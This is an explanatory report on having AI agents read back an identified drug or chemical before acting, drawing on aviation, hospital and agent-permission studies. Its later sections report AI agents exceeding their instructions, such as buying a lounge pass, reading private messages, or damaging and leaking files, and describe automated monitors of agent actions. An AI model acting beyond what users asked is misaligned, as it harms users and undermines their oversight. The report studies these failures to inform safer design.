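# Reading back the identified drug or chemical to the user before an AI agent acts

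## What a substance read-back is and which errors it can catch

A read-back repeats an instruction to the person who gave it, before anyone acts on it, so that they can correct any misunderstanding. Pilots read back clearances to air traffic controllers, and nurses read back medicine orders that doctors give by telephone. In a substance read-back, an AI agent shows the user which drug or chemical it has identified and waits for an answer before acting. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that can take actions such as placing an order or running a laboratory robot.

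The step exists because people name substances loosely, while computers act on database records. A doctor may say "clonidine, point one" and be clear to a colleague, but a pharmacy system needs one particular entry, with an identifier, and the agent has to choose it. If the agent chooses an entry for something the user did not mean, it has made a substitution, and every later step will use that entry as the order.

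### From the user's words to the action

Suppose a doctor tells an agent to order clonidine, a blood pressure medicine, in 0.1 mg tablets. The agent must first extract the name and strength from what it heard or read, and it can make a mistake at this step. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2006) describes a nurse who understood Klonopin 0.1 mg when the prescriber meant clonidine 0.1 mg. Klonopin is a brand of clonazepam, a sedative for seizures and panic disorder. Safety specialists use the term "look-alike, sound-alike" for names of different substances that people easily confuse in writing or speech. Typing the order prevents mishearing but not misspelling, and language models also make mistakes with drug names.

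The agent searches a database for the name and gets back a list of candidate records. Even the right name can match several. Clonidine, for example, comes as an ordinary tablet, an extended-release tablet and a weekly skin patch, and each has a "0.1 mg" version (the patch releases that much per day). The agent resolves the request by matching the user's words to one of these records, which is then called the resolved record. It sends the order, and the pharmacy fills whatever that record describes. The doctor's own words may still be in a log, but they no longer affect the order.

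For medicines in the United States, the record is often a concept in RxNorm, a National Library of Medicine system that gives medicines normalized names and unique identifiers so that hospital and pharmacy computers can exchange drug information without ambiguity. According to the library's *RxNorm Technical Documentation*, the name of a clinical drug combines its ingredients, strengths and form. The library's tutorial *Health Data Standards and Terminologies* gives the example of several differently written naproxen products that all map to "naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet", number 198013. The name nearly always leaves out package size, so a user who confirms which tablet is meant still hasn't confirmed how many to send.

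Chemicals have other identifiers. A CAS number is a number that the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to a substance; naphthalene's is 91-20-3. An InChIKey is a 27-character code that software computes from the molecular structure, so anyone who draws the same molecule gets the same key. Naphthalene's is UFWIBTONFRDIAS-UHFFFAOYSA-N. A PubChem number identifies a compound's entry in PubChem, a free database run by the US National Institutes of Health, where naphthalene is compound 931.

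### Where the step would sit in present systems

Oracle (2026) has added order writing to its Clinical AI Agent, which listens to a medical appointment and drafts orders for tests, imaging and new or refilled prescriptions, for the physician to review and approve. The agent fills in each draft using the patient's order history, the physician's favourites and the organization's preferences, so a draft may contain a strength or form that nobody said aloud during the appointment. A read-back would belong on the review screen, just before the physician approves the order.

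Sometimes the user is a patient. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes Doctronic, a chatbot in a Utah pilot that asks residents about their prescriptions, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid one, and can then renew it and send it to a local pharmacy. In July 2026 doctors still reviewed every refill, though the company expected to move to full automation soon. By October the state had also approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, under three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). As doctors review less, more of the checking falls to patients, and some of them will know their pill by its colour or purpose and only vaguely by name.

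*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that turn a plain-language request into a protocol for Big Kahuna, a laboratory robot that dispenses liquids into vials. The simplest test request was for eight samples of naphthalene in methanol. One agent goes over the description with the user and asks about doubtful details such as purity or concentration. Another calculates amounts using molecular weights from PubChem, and a person checks the steps before the robot runs them.

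A harder test included both lithium tetrafluoroborate and lithium hexafluorophosphate in the same set of experiments. If an agent looked up the second salt when the user meant the first, it would calculate one millimole as 152 mg instead of 94 mg, even with correct arithmetic. To catch this error, a read-back would have to come after the lookup and before the software writes the robot's instruction file. Before AutoLabs, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), a scientist and an engineer could spend weeks refining the design of such experiments together. That gave the engineer plenty of chances to ask which salt the scientist meant.

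### Three ways to reach the wrong substance

An order can be wrong because the user named the wrong substance, the agent misread a correct name, or the agent matched a correctly read name to the wrong record. These errors may look alike to the patient, but a read-back affects each one differently.

When the user has named the wrong substance, displaying the name alone just repeats the mistake. A doctor who says "Klonopin" while thinking of a patient's blood pressure may notice the slip on seeing the name written down, but a doctor who believes that Klonopin lowers blood pressure will confirm it. To catch the second error, the display needs a distinguishing field, an item such as class or purpose that differs between the substance meant and the one named. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory similarly recommends including the purpose in all medication orders, because most of the sound-alike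 pairs in its reports treat different conditions.

A read-back should not be expected to catch an order that is heard correctly but is unsafe for the patient. The same article describes a nurse who took a spoken order for the antibiotic Zosyn for a patient with a documented penicillin allergy. She heard the order correctly, but neither she nor the physician realized that the drug was unsafe for this patient. The patient received two doses, without harm, before the pharmacy pointed out the next day that Zosyn derives from penicillin. Had the nurse read the order back, the physician would presumably have confirmed it, because Zosyn was the intended drug. Showing "penicillin antibiotic" beside the name might have alerted one of them, but an automatic check against the allergy list is the better tool for this kind of error.

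Hospitals first adopted read-backs to catch misreading. If a doctor said "clonidine" and the screen shows "Klonopin", the doctor can see the discrepancy, though the resemblance that misled the agent can also mislead a hurried reader. Reading the name back aloud is riskier because the doctor can mishear a sound-alike name just as the agent did. Numbers can be misheard too. In one of the Pennsylvania cases, a patient told her doctor that she took five 30 mg phenobarbital tablets at bedtime, and the doctor wrote down 530 mg. A pharmacist called to clarify and learned that the correct total was 150 mg. If the doctor had repeated "five thirty milligrams" aloud, the patient could easily have agreed. For this reason, the advisory suggests spelling unfamiliar names and pronouncing digits one at a time.

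Repeating a drug's name doesn't catch the error when the agent has chosen the wrong record for a correct name. If the user says clonidine and the agent shows only "clonidine", the user will agree, and the order may go out for the patch when the user wanted a different form. The read-back therefore has to show the content of the record. In a study at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, which the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory summarizes, senior doctors gave orders aloud on ward rounds and residents entered them into a computer. Among 70 orders entered without a read-back, two were for the wrong drug. After the residents began reading back what they had entered, the researchers found no errors of any kind in 75 orders. The study was too small, and its before-and-after comparison too simple, to show how much protection to expect. But the residents were reading from the entry the hospital would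 act on, and an agent's read-back should do the same.

Only the user can confirm that the agent has identified the substance they meant. A pharmacist or a second AI model can judge whether an order is plausible, and will catch a dose that would harm anyone. But clonidine and clonazepam are both reasonable to prescribe, and pharmacological knowledge can't show which one the doctor meant. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory states that, for telephone orders, only the prescriber can verify that the recipient heard the message correctly.

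### Who checks whom, and what happened at Cali

In aviation, the controller issues a clearance, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes, a step called the hearback. A hearback error is a wrong read-back that the controller leaves uncorrected. When an AI agent reads back a substance, the agent has the pilot's role and the user has the controller's. But the user is less prepared to catch mistakes. Controllers train for this and do it all day, and even they let some wrong read-backs through, while someone renewing a prescription on a phone has had no training in it.

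The closest aviation case to a substance error is the crash of American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 that hit a mountain while descending to Cali, Colombia, on 20 December 1995. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people aboard. The Colombian aviation authority's *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (Aeronautica Civil, 1996) mainly blames a poorly prepared approach that the crew did not abandon despite many warning signs. The crew's choice of a wrong navigation beacon was one of the events that led to the crash, and the report reconstructs it in unusual detail.

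The flight was running late, and the crew accepted an offer to land straight in from the north, which left them little time to prepare. The new route led to a radio beacon named Rozo. The captain asked to fly direct to Rozo, the controller said "affirmative", and the captain repeated the name back, so everybody agreed on the name of the beacon.

The approach chart gave Rozo's identifier as R, and one of the pilots entered R into the flight management computer. Colombia had assigned that letter to two beacons on the same frequency, Rozo and Romeo, which was in Bogotá. The navigation database could not hold the same key twice, so its supplier, Jeppesen Sanderson, had given R to Romeo and filed Rozo under its full name. It chose Romeo because Bogotá was the larger city with the larger airport. Entering R produced a list of twelve beacons, nearest first, with Romeo at the top and Rozo missing.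 The pilot picked the top entry, which the investigators considered logical, and executed the change.

Romeo was 132 nautical miles away, which is also the figure in Flight Safety Foundation's *Data-Entry Errors Can Lead Aircraft Off Course*. (FAA's *American Airlines Flight 965, N651AA* gives about 150, probably because it measures from Rozo. The coordinates in the accident report put Romeo 150 nautical miles from Rozo and 132 from Tulua, the beacon the aircraft had just passed.) The autopilot turned the aircraft left, towards Bogotá, as it continued to descend. The aircraft flew east for about a minute before the pilots turned back towards the runway's centreline, and by then a mountain lay between the aircraft and the centreline.

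The equivalent error with a substance would be matching a correct name to the wrong record. The spoken read-back could not have caught the Rozo error because it took place between two people who both meant Rozo, before the computer selected a record.

The pilots could have checked the record itself on the map display. When investigators entered R in a simulator, the display showed the proposed course as a white dashed line running off the screen to the east-northeast, although Cali lay to the south. The line turned solid only when the change was executed. American Airlines also required its pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing such a change. Aeronautica Civil found that the pilot who made this change had done neither, and attributed this mainly to time pressure that the crew had brought on themselves.

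An exchange two minutes earlier had gone wrong in a more familiar way. The controller cleared the flight to the Cali beacon and asked for a report at Tulua, on the way. The captain read this back as cleared "direct" to Cali, a word the controller had not used, and asked whether everything was correct. The controller replied, "Affirmative." The captain then entered the direct route, and the computer removed the points in between, including Tulua, from the map, which partly explains why the crew later struggled to work out where they were. The report treats the misunderstanding as the captain's and finds that the controller neither caused nor contributed to the accident. Still, the controller's one-word reply covered a beacon, a reporting point, an altitude and a pressure setting, so it is hard to know which of these he had checked.

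An AI agent can make the same kind of error as the crew of Flight 965. It sends a short key to a database it did not build, gets back a list ordered for other purposes, and may take the top entry without any sign that the right one is missing. However, a pilot typing a letter differs from a language model searching a drug database, and one accident can't show how often agents will pick the wrong record. A designer can give the user an equivalent of the dashed line by generating the read-back from the retrieved record and including a detail that would look wrong to the user if the record were wrong. Getting the user to look at it is harder. The crew of Flight 965 missed the error even though the line was in front of them and a company rule required them to check.

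## How often people catch a wrong read-back in aviation and hospitals

Air traffic controllers correct from 8% to 89% of wrong read-backs, depending on where they work and what the researcher counts as wrong. This catch rate can be measured because control facilities record their radio traffic. A researcher can play the recordings, mark every read-back that differs from the instruction, and count how many the controller corrected. Hospitals rarely record the calls in which doctors give orders, so hospital studies measure other things.

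### What controllers corrected on tape

*An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) examined 48 hours of recordings from ten US control towers, where controllers clear aircraft to take off, land and cross runways. A former controller and two pilots reviewed the tapes and found 8,444 substantive messages and 19 wrong read-backs. Controllers corrected twelve of the wrong read-backs and missed seven, or 37%. Because there were only 19 errors, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%.

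The most common error was confusing the left and right runways of the same number, which accounted for four or five of the 19 (the report's own counts differ). Parallel runways share a number, so "one six left" and "one six right" differ only in the last word, much as look-alike drug names differ in a few letters. In one exchange, a controller moved a pilot to runway 16 left, but the pilot had been expecting 16 right and read that back. In another, the controller gave a heading of 135 and runway 12, and the pilot read back a heading of 120. The controller missed this and later had to correct the aircraft's course. Medicine orders also put several numbers side by side, such as strength, dose and quantity, and people can mix them up in the same way.

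Pilots read back only 65% of the messages, in full or in part. They answered most of the rest with "roger" or a click of the microphone, which gave the controller nothing to check. An agent's designer can prevent these omissions by making the software read back every order.

Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, report on tape studies of other kinds of control. Controllers corrected 89% of wrong read-backs en route (between airports), 60% in approach control (around busy airports) and 50% on the ground. Cardosi et al. suspected that the controller's workload at the time explained the differences, but radio tapes don't show what else the controller was doing.

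*The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) analysed 52 hours of recordings from the five busiest approach facilities in the contiguous United States. It found 723 errors, in about 6% of read-backs, and controllers left 665 of them (92%) uncorrected.

Much of the difference comes from how errors were counted. Prinzo and colleagues compared each read-back with the wording that the Federal Aviation Administration prescribes. If a controller said "climb and maintain one two thousand" and the pilot answered "twelve", they counted an omission, although the controller would hardly have misunderstood. The 461 omissions made up 64% of the errors, and controllers corrected only 8 of them. Under a looser standard that allowed partial numbers and some missing words, 1.3% of read-backs were wrong, close to the rate in the older studies.

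Controllers also sometimes notice a read-back error but leave it uncorrected. Researchers sitting beside them often hear them whisper "close enough" after a faulty read-back. The controller can see the aircraft on radar and step in if it goes the wrong way.

The errors most relevant to substance read-backs are those in which the pilot read back a different number from the one the controller gave. Controllers corrected 38 of these 128 errors (30%). Some of the other 90 may have been harmless in context, so controllers probably noticed more than 30%, but the correction rate is still worryingly low for trained listeners.

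| Recordings | What counted as wrong | Share corrected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route | Content that differed from the instruction | 89% | Cardosi and colleagues |
| Tower | Content that differed from the instruction | 63% (12 of 19) | Cardosi |
| Approach, 1990s | Content that differed from the instruction | 60% | Cardosi and colleagues |
| Ground | Content that differed from the instruction | 50% | Cardosi and colleagues |
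| Approach, 2003–04 | Any error, including dropped words | 8% (58 of 723) | Prinzo and colleagues |
| Approach, 2003–04 | A different number only | 30% (38 of 128) | Prinzo and colleagues |

Aviation can tolerate these miss rates because many other things can prevent a missed error from causing an accident. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) roughly estimates that US towers have one runway incursion, meaning an aircraft on a runway without permission, for every 163,000 read-back errors that controllers fail to correct. A substance order has fewer later checks, and none can show which drug the user meant.

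### Why listeners miss errors

Cardosi and colleagues studied why errors get through by reading 386 incident reports that pilots and controllers had sent to a confidential US reporting system. The most common causes in the reports were similar call signs (15% of reports), pilots hearing what they expected to hear (13%) and controller workload (11%). The reports include accounts from people who had just missed something, but they can't show how common each cause is overall, because people choose what to report and usually do so after something has gone wrong.

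Expectation affects the listener as well as the speaker. More than 99% of read-backs are correct, so a controller expects a correct one and may hear it even when the pilot has said something else. Experience doesn't prevent this. One pilot wrote that after 27 years of flying he found it easier, not harder, to hear things in a clearance that were not there. An accurate agent will create the same expectation in its users. After a hundred correct read-backs, a doctor has good reason to assume the next one is correct too.

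Cardosi and colleagues advise controllers to stress any instruction that differs from what the pilot has been told to expect, for example "clear to land runway 23 right, that's 23 right". An agent could do something similar when the drug or chemical it has identified differs from the patient's last prescription or the laboratory's usual reagent.

Listeners also have other work. A controller often plans the next transmission while listening to a reply. One controller who missed an error had been briefing a colleague about to take over, while a supervisor passed on information about a configuration change. In the tower study, three of the seven missed errors followed messages that ended by telling the pilot to change frequency. Cardosi draws no conclusion from so few cases, but the controller had nearly finished dealing with those aircraft. A doctor approving an order at the end of an appointment,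 with the next patient waiting, is in much the same position.

A call sign is the name by which a controller addresses an aircraft, usually an airline and a flight number. Similar call signs were involved in 54% of the 68 reports in which a pilot accepted a clearance meant for somebody else. On the tower tapes, pilots answered 81 times with a call sign different from the one the controller had used, and more than half of these errors went uncorrected. The other call sign belonged to another aircraft on the frequency only once, when the pilot accepted that flight's clearance to land. Controllers may therefore have learned to let call-sign errors pass. A drug name that is wrong by a few letters, however, may well belong to another drug.

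Message length matters too, although most of the evidence concerns the person reading back rather than the person listening. Cardosi summarizes an earlier study of en route traffic in which clearances with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of messages but 26% of read-back errors. In approach control, Prinzo and colleagues found errors in 3.8% of read-backs of messages with one topic, such as an altitude or a speed, and in 25.7% of those with four. Length made little difference in the towers, probably because pilots knew the standard instructions and could predict much of what they would hear.

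These figures reflect the limits of pilots' memory, and a computer does not lose a strength between receiving it and displaying it. But the user has more items to compare, and can miss an error among them. In one report, a controller told a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet and to turn when leaving 3,000. The pilot read back "13" for the first altitude and "2" for the second. The controllers, who had a trainee working in heavy traffic, caught the wrong turning altitude but missed the other error. Someone who has just corrected the strength in an order may likewise feel that the checking is done.

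Corrections can also fail. In a transcript that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a controller at New York's Kennedy airport told a pilot to cross runway "three one left", and the pilot read back "one three left". The controller repeated the instruction, but the pilot made the same mistake again and got it right only on the third read-back. If a user rejects an agent's first record, the agent should read back the replacement as carefully as the original.

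Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot*, repeated the count on 51 hours of en route traffic. By their strict standard, 71% of 3,799 read-backs were faulty, nearly always because the pilot had left out a word such as "point". Only 4.0% contained wrong or swapped content. They advise controllers to put no more than three topics in a message and to repeat place names on the route, spelling them out if necessary. Names gave pilots particular trouble. About two-thirds of their requests to repeat or confirm a message involved messages that named a location or control facility. Drug names present the same difficulty for an agent that works by voice.

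In 18% of the errors in the incident reports, the controller misspoke, the pilot repeated the words correctly, and the controller failed to notice the mistake. Cardosi and colleagues call this a Type II hearback error. For example, one controller meant to give a heading of 050 but said 200, then didn't correct the pilot who read back 200. The equivalent with a substance is a doctor who means clonidine but says "Klonopin", sees "Klonopin" on the screen and approves it. How often people catch their own slips from a read-back is unknown, because a controller who notices one in time has no incident to report.

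### Accepting something you did not choose

Psychologists have tested whether people notice when they receive something other than what they picked. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

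Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at once. Including swaps they later said they had suspected, they detected no more than 26%. They missed swaps between similar faces no more often than swaps between dissimilar ones. Many went on to explain the choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

The effect extends beyond photographs to food, drink and moral opinions. In 2010 Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a tasting stall in a supermarket and asked 180 shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas. They then gave each shopper a second sample, secretly taken from the product the shopper had turned down. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In a 2012 survey on moral questions, the same group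 reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them, and 69% of the 160 respondents accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view.

There are good reasons to expect people to catch more errors when checking a medicine. The participants had no cause to suspect a swap, and nothing depended on their noticing, whereas a read-back openly asks the user to look for a mistake. A doctor who orders clonidine for high blood pressure can also recognize that a sedative doesn't fit that purpose, while people can prefer one face to another without a reason. A patient who knows a tablet only as "the small white one" is more like the shopper with the jam. The detection rates therefore can't be applied directly to substances, but they do undermine the assumption that people are certain to notice when they get something they did not ask for.

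The explanations suggest a risk in having an agent display the drug and then ask the user what it is for. The question is meant to make the user think, but some users might just find a plausible reason for whatever is on the screen. A purpose that the user gave in the original request, before seeing any record, is better evidence of what they meant.

### What hospitals require and what they have measured

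The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has required read-backs since 2003. A nurse or pharmacist who takes an order by telephone must write it down, read it back and get confirmation from the person who gave it. The same applies to critical test results that a laboratory reports by telephone. The listener writes first so that the read-back repeats the written record rather than their memory of the call.

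The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, surveyed health workers in 2017 and concluded that reading back was "not widespread", fourteen years after it became a requirement. A busy nurse can skip the step or just say "got it", much as a pilot can say "roger" instead of repeating an instruction.

Laboratory calls provide the clearest count of errors. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) had laboratory staff ask the people they phoned with critical results to repeat them. In 822 calls, the staff found 29 errors (3.5%). This rate is several times higher than in the tower recordings, so the step was evidently worth the few seconds it took. But the count includes only the errors the staff noticed, so it can't be used to calculate what share of all errors they caught.

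The Cincinnati study, in which errors disappeared once residents read back their entries, has a similar limit. Nobody inserted wrong orders to test whether the senior doctors would object, and they may have had very few wrong read-backs to catch.

Boyd and colleagues (2014) measured how read-back affects the person who repeats the information. In 88 simulated emergencies, a nurse or assistant knew facts about the patient and had to call in an anaesthetist who did not. Compared with anaesthetists who made no reply, those who repeated a fact aloud were 8.27 times more likely to know it afterwards, and those who replied without repeating it were 3.16 times more likely. The researchers did not assign anaesthetists to repeat particular facts, so part of the effect may come from people repeating facts they were already paying attention to.

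That benefit may not carry over to an AI agent. In the simulation, repeating information helped the anaesthetists remember it. When an agent repeats an order, the user only reads or listens, and may take in no more than the anaesthetists who stayed silent.

The US Institute of Medicine graded the evidence for structured verbal orders as limited, and the studies here fit that judgement. They support read-back as a low-effort step that finds real errors, but they don't show what share of wrong drugs a doctor will catch, which is the number a designer most needs.

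### Software that compares the instruction with the read-back

A computer could also listen for mismatches that people miss. Chen and colleagues, at the research organization MITRE, designed such a monitor for control towers. Speech recognition turns the controller's instruction and the pilot's reply into text. The software pairs them by call sign, extracts the command and its details from each (for example "cross" and "runway 31 left"), and compares them. If they differ, or if the pilot gives no read-back, the software gives the controller a moment to react before raising an alert.

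Ten retired controllers advised on the display. They wanted to see the instruction and the read-back together, with the difference marked. They rejected a feature that would have suggested what to say next because they felt it took too much of the decision away from the controller.

Deciding which differences matter was harder than finding them. In 150 exchanges at Kennedy airport, controllers accepted read-backs in a different order, read-backs without the direction of a turn, and even "See ya" as a reply to a change of frequency. They insisted on a correction in only three. A monitor that required identical wording would have raised false alarms constantly. A drug monitor would face the same problem. It should accept "clonazepam" as a read-back of "Klonopin", but not a clonidine patch as a read-back of a clonidine tablet.

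The MITRE team tested a simple rule on 220 instructions to stop short of a runway. Pilots had read back 199 completely and left out something essential in 21. The software flagged 19 of the 21, but it also raised 18 false alerts on the complete read-backs, so almost half of its alerts were wrong. Because all 21 errors were omissions, the test didn't measure how well the software would catch a pilot who named the wrong runway, which is the closer parallel to a wrong drug.

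False alerts become a bigger problem when errors are rare. If 1% of read-backs were wrong and the software kept the same rates, then among 1,000 read-backs it would flag about nine of the ten wrong ones and about 90 of the correct ones, or ten false alerts for each real one. Much of the problem came from the speech recognition, an older program that got 15% of controllers' words and 32% of pilots' words wrong. Current speech recognition is far better, and an agent that receives typed requests doesn't need it.

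Recent systems use language models for the comparison. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a small trained classifier with a general-purpose language model. The classifier first proposes a label for the exchange: correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard, or not a read-back. The software then retrieves similar exchanges with known labels and gives them to the language model as examples. The language model identifies the intent and key values in each message, compares them, and assigns the final label.

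On 1,140 test exchanges, this system chose the right label 91% of the time, compared with 87% for the classifier alone and 43% for the same language model with only written instructions. Combining the two helped most with read-backs that contained a wrong value, where accuracy rose from 72% to 91%. The system still mislabeled 24 of the 268 incorrect read-backs. The 43% result matters to designers who plan to have a language model check its own read-back, because a detailed prompt was not enough even for a task that looks like simple comparison.

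The test was also easier than real control-room conditions. Deng and colleagues used transcripts typed by trained controllers, so the system did not have to handle misheard speech. They made the faulty read-backs by altering correct ones, because real errors are too rare to collect in quantity. Real errors tend to come from similar sounds and habit, as when someone confuses left and right runways, and artificial ones may be easier to spot. More than 40% of the test exchanges contained a fault, compared with fewer than 1% on the tower tapes, so the overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many false alerts a controller would face in a day.

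A substance agent could use this kind of software before it shows the user anything. If the user asked for 0.1 mg and the record contains 0.3 mg, a program can find the difference without the fatigue or expectation that can make a person miss it. It can also find a missing strength or a form that contradicts the request. But it can't determine whether a user who has said only "clonidine" wants the tablet or the patch, and it would have found no mismatch in the radio exchange at Cali.

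Such software also cannot detect a user's own slip, because it always treats the instruction as correct. When Deng and colleagues' system finds a faulty read-back, it generates a correction by moving the call sign to the end of the controller's instruction. If a doctor said "Klonopin" but meant clonidine, and the agent happened to choose clonidine, a monitor of this design would flag clonidine as an error and replace it with Klonopin.

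## Deciding when the agent should ask

Each read-back takes the user a few seconds and leaves them with less attention for the next one. This decline in attention over repeated confirmation requests is called confirmation fatigue. It can end in rubber-stamping, which is approving requests without checking them. The best measurements of both come from programmers whose AI agents ask permission before running commands or changing files.

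### What repeated questions do to the person answering

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people catch a dangerous request among ordinary ones from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

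The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, a language model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did as well in long sessions as in short ones. The testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

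Anthropic was arguing for its own product, as the article announced that this check, called auto mode, would replace permission prompts as the default on several subscription plans. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. Those who had already answered fifty prompts may also have been people who clicked faster from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

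A swapped drug name could be easier to spot than a dangerous command, because a doctor who has just asked for a drug can compare the screen with that request, whereas the testers had to judge a command the agent had chosen. It could also be harder to spot, because an order for clonazepam looks as ordinary as an order for clonidine, while a command that wipes a database stands out from routine commands. The experiment can't show which effect is larger, so its catch rates are a reason for caution about substance read-backs, but they can't be used to estimate how often users would catch a wrong name.

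In everyday use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its permission prompts for single actions. The low rate for single actions doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. The gap probably overstates the difference in attention, because plans contain more to disagree with and rejecting one may only mean asking for a change. Even so, a chemist may read one list of twelve reagents more carefully than twelve separate prompts.

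Some users turn the questions off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. A hospital could remove that setting, but its doctors could still click through the questions without reading them.

Doctors often override the alerts that prescribing software shows when an order breaks a rule, for example because two drugs interact. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that the software at two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient medication orders, and that staff overrode 95% of all alerts.

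Many alerts are irrelevant, so overriding one can be appropriate. In the 23 studies, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. But according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), overriding becomes a habit, and clinicians then overlook the alerts that could prevent harm. Read-backs of correct orders can similarly make confirming a habit, because the right answer is nearly always yes.

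Prescribers accept narrower alerts more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign that they were tiring of the alerts. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, compared with about 96% (calculated from the paper's counts) when the patient had not. An agent that questions a routine refill will probably meet similar resistance.

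It also matters whether the software requires a response from the doctor. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in 2024. Reminders let the doctor continue and held back 0.99% of prescriptions. Warnings, which required a revision or a written reason, held back 54.2%. Mandatory stops, which required a revision, held back 96.9%. The levels presumably covered problems of different severity, and a mandatory stop succeeds almost by definition. But the reminder figure suggests that an agent gains very little by displaying "ordering clonidine patch" while it goes ahead with the order.

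### Why people approve what they have not read

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about their agents' permission requests and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on handling requests, 48% believed they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to overestimate how careful they are.

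Familiarity did the most to make people less careful. One interviewee clicked through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Time also mattered. Another interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent. Others relied on a protected test environment to limit the damage, which a doctor ordering a real drug can't do. People paid more attention when a request looked risky or odd: 77% checked more carefully when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when the request was unexpected. Users may also check a read-back more carefully if it appears only when something is unusual.

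Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference. An agent that stops asking about a drug because the doctor has approved it twenty times may be relying on approvals the doctor gave without reading the prompts.

Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more selective. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's instructions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of those seven. For another group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overstepped. This group approved 46% of the seven, even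 though those seven made up most of the requests they saw.

Neither group answered enough questions for fatigue to build up as it did among Anthropic's testers. Some people may also have wanted the lounge pass, whereas hardly anyone wants the wrong drug. Still, Yan's result suggests that asking only a few questions doesn't guarantee careful answers.

A third group in the study set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules (81%), then approved 67% of the overstepping actions the agent asked them about. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so comparisons with the other groups are less reliable. But the result suggests that a settings page won't solve the problem of when to read back a drug or chemical. Many doctors would probably choose "always ask",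 which sounds safe but leaves every decision for later.

Prompts also fail when they don't show the user what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. A read-back that shows only "clonidine" likewise leaves out the effect of approving it.

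### Better-supported reviewers or fewer questions

Anthropic responds to fatigue by taking most decisions away from the person. It justifies this by citing the 89% catch rate and the fact that software doesn't tire. It also reports data from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways.

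Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw the opposite lesson in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising an agent erodes the attention and skill needed to supervise it, and that developers make this worse by designing around the agent and leaving the reviewer to adapt. If they are right, the 13.6% figure reflects what people catch with poor prompts and no support, and letting software make the decision would further weaken reviewers' judgement.

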